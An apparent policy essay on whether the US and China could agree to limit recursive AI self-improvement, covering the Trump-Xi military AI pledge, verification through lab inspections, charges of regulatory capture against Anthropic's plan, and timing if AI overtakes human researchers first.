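The most specific commitment concerns weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterward, and Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Even a written agreement would govern only the use of weapons, leaving AI companies free to automate their research.

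A limit on recursion would need a definition, inspections, a penalty and a rule for companies already over the limit. The published accounts of the two summits describe none of these.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a voluntary halt would last. They argue that armed forces want some of the abilities that are supposed to prompt a halt, such as hacking. They also argue that a treaty without verification would be "toothless" because each side would keep working for fear that the other was doing so in secret. They expect that, without a threat of force, some states would break their promises and start a recursion.

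The point about armed forces is weaker against a limit on how companies build AI than against a ban on dangerous abilities, because a government could keep using its existing hacking tools while people directed the research on new ones. The demand for force supports combining a treaty with MAIM, since the treaty would identify the offender and the threat of sabotage would give it a reason to comply.

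Verification remains the weak point. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. METR's inspection of Anthropic gives this some support, since outsiders gained access and learned a good deal. They had trouble measuring how much AI had sped up research, but inspectors under a treaty could check something easier, such as whether a new model had started work before the end of its wait. A company's computers can record which model worked on which project. The company could forge these records, but an agent-run lab produces so many that forging a consistent set would be difficult.

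American evaluators in an American company would not reassure the Chinese government. Chinese inspectors would have to see the same records, and Anthropic would not even let METR publish its best evidence. Mutual inspections would be fairer, but each side would still be admitting people who might steal what they saw.

### Whose rules would they be?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation to its own advantage. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, leading developers had been more receptive to the September essay, but policymakers were far from a consensus.

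One reply is that the plan applies only at or near the frontier, so it spares small companies, and that Anthropic has accepted a delay and moved more than a hundred staff to safety work. This answers the charge that the rules would crush start-ups, but does less to answer the charge that they would protect the leaders. A company about to overtake Anthropic would also be near the frontier, and testers could block its next model.

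The suspicion would do more damage abroad. A violation singles out a company only if other governments regard the rule as fair, and Beijing might see a rule drafted in San Francisco as one more American export control. Rules that Chinese researchers had helped write, as they did with the safeguards of Clymer and colleagues, would be harder to dismiss. Interest in China may also have grown. Thorbecke (2026) argues in a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that the Chinese AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

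The American government could start with companies at home, but it has so far preferred voluntary measures. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord Trump and six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was voluntary, so, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, it creates no legal obligation that Beijing could hold anyone to.

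### If the crossing comes first

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, and a treaty with inspections could easily come later. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the safety practices they considered needed more than two years of preparation. They also warned that coordination becomes harder as more developers reach the frontier, so a late agreement would have to satisfy more parties in less time.

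But the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and a wait could begin before a treaty was finished. The US and Chinese governments could each require their own companies by law to wait. Neither would need the other's permission, though each would want evidence that the other was doing the same.

An agreement could also come after the crossing, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came after five countries had tested bombs. That treaty could exempt those five and still restrain nearly every other country. If all the leading AI developers had crossed, a treaty that exempted them would restrain only the companies that mattered least. Governments would therefore have to make the leaders stop recursions that were already running, and each government would want the others' companies to stop first. They could try to stop all the companies on the same day, with inspectors in every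 data centre, but they would have to agree on the inspectors beforehand.
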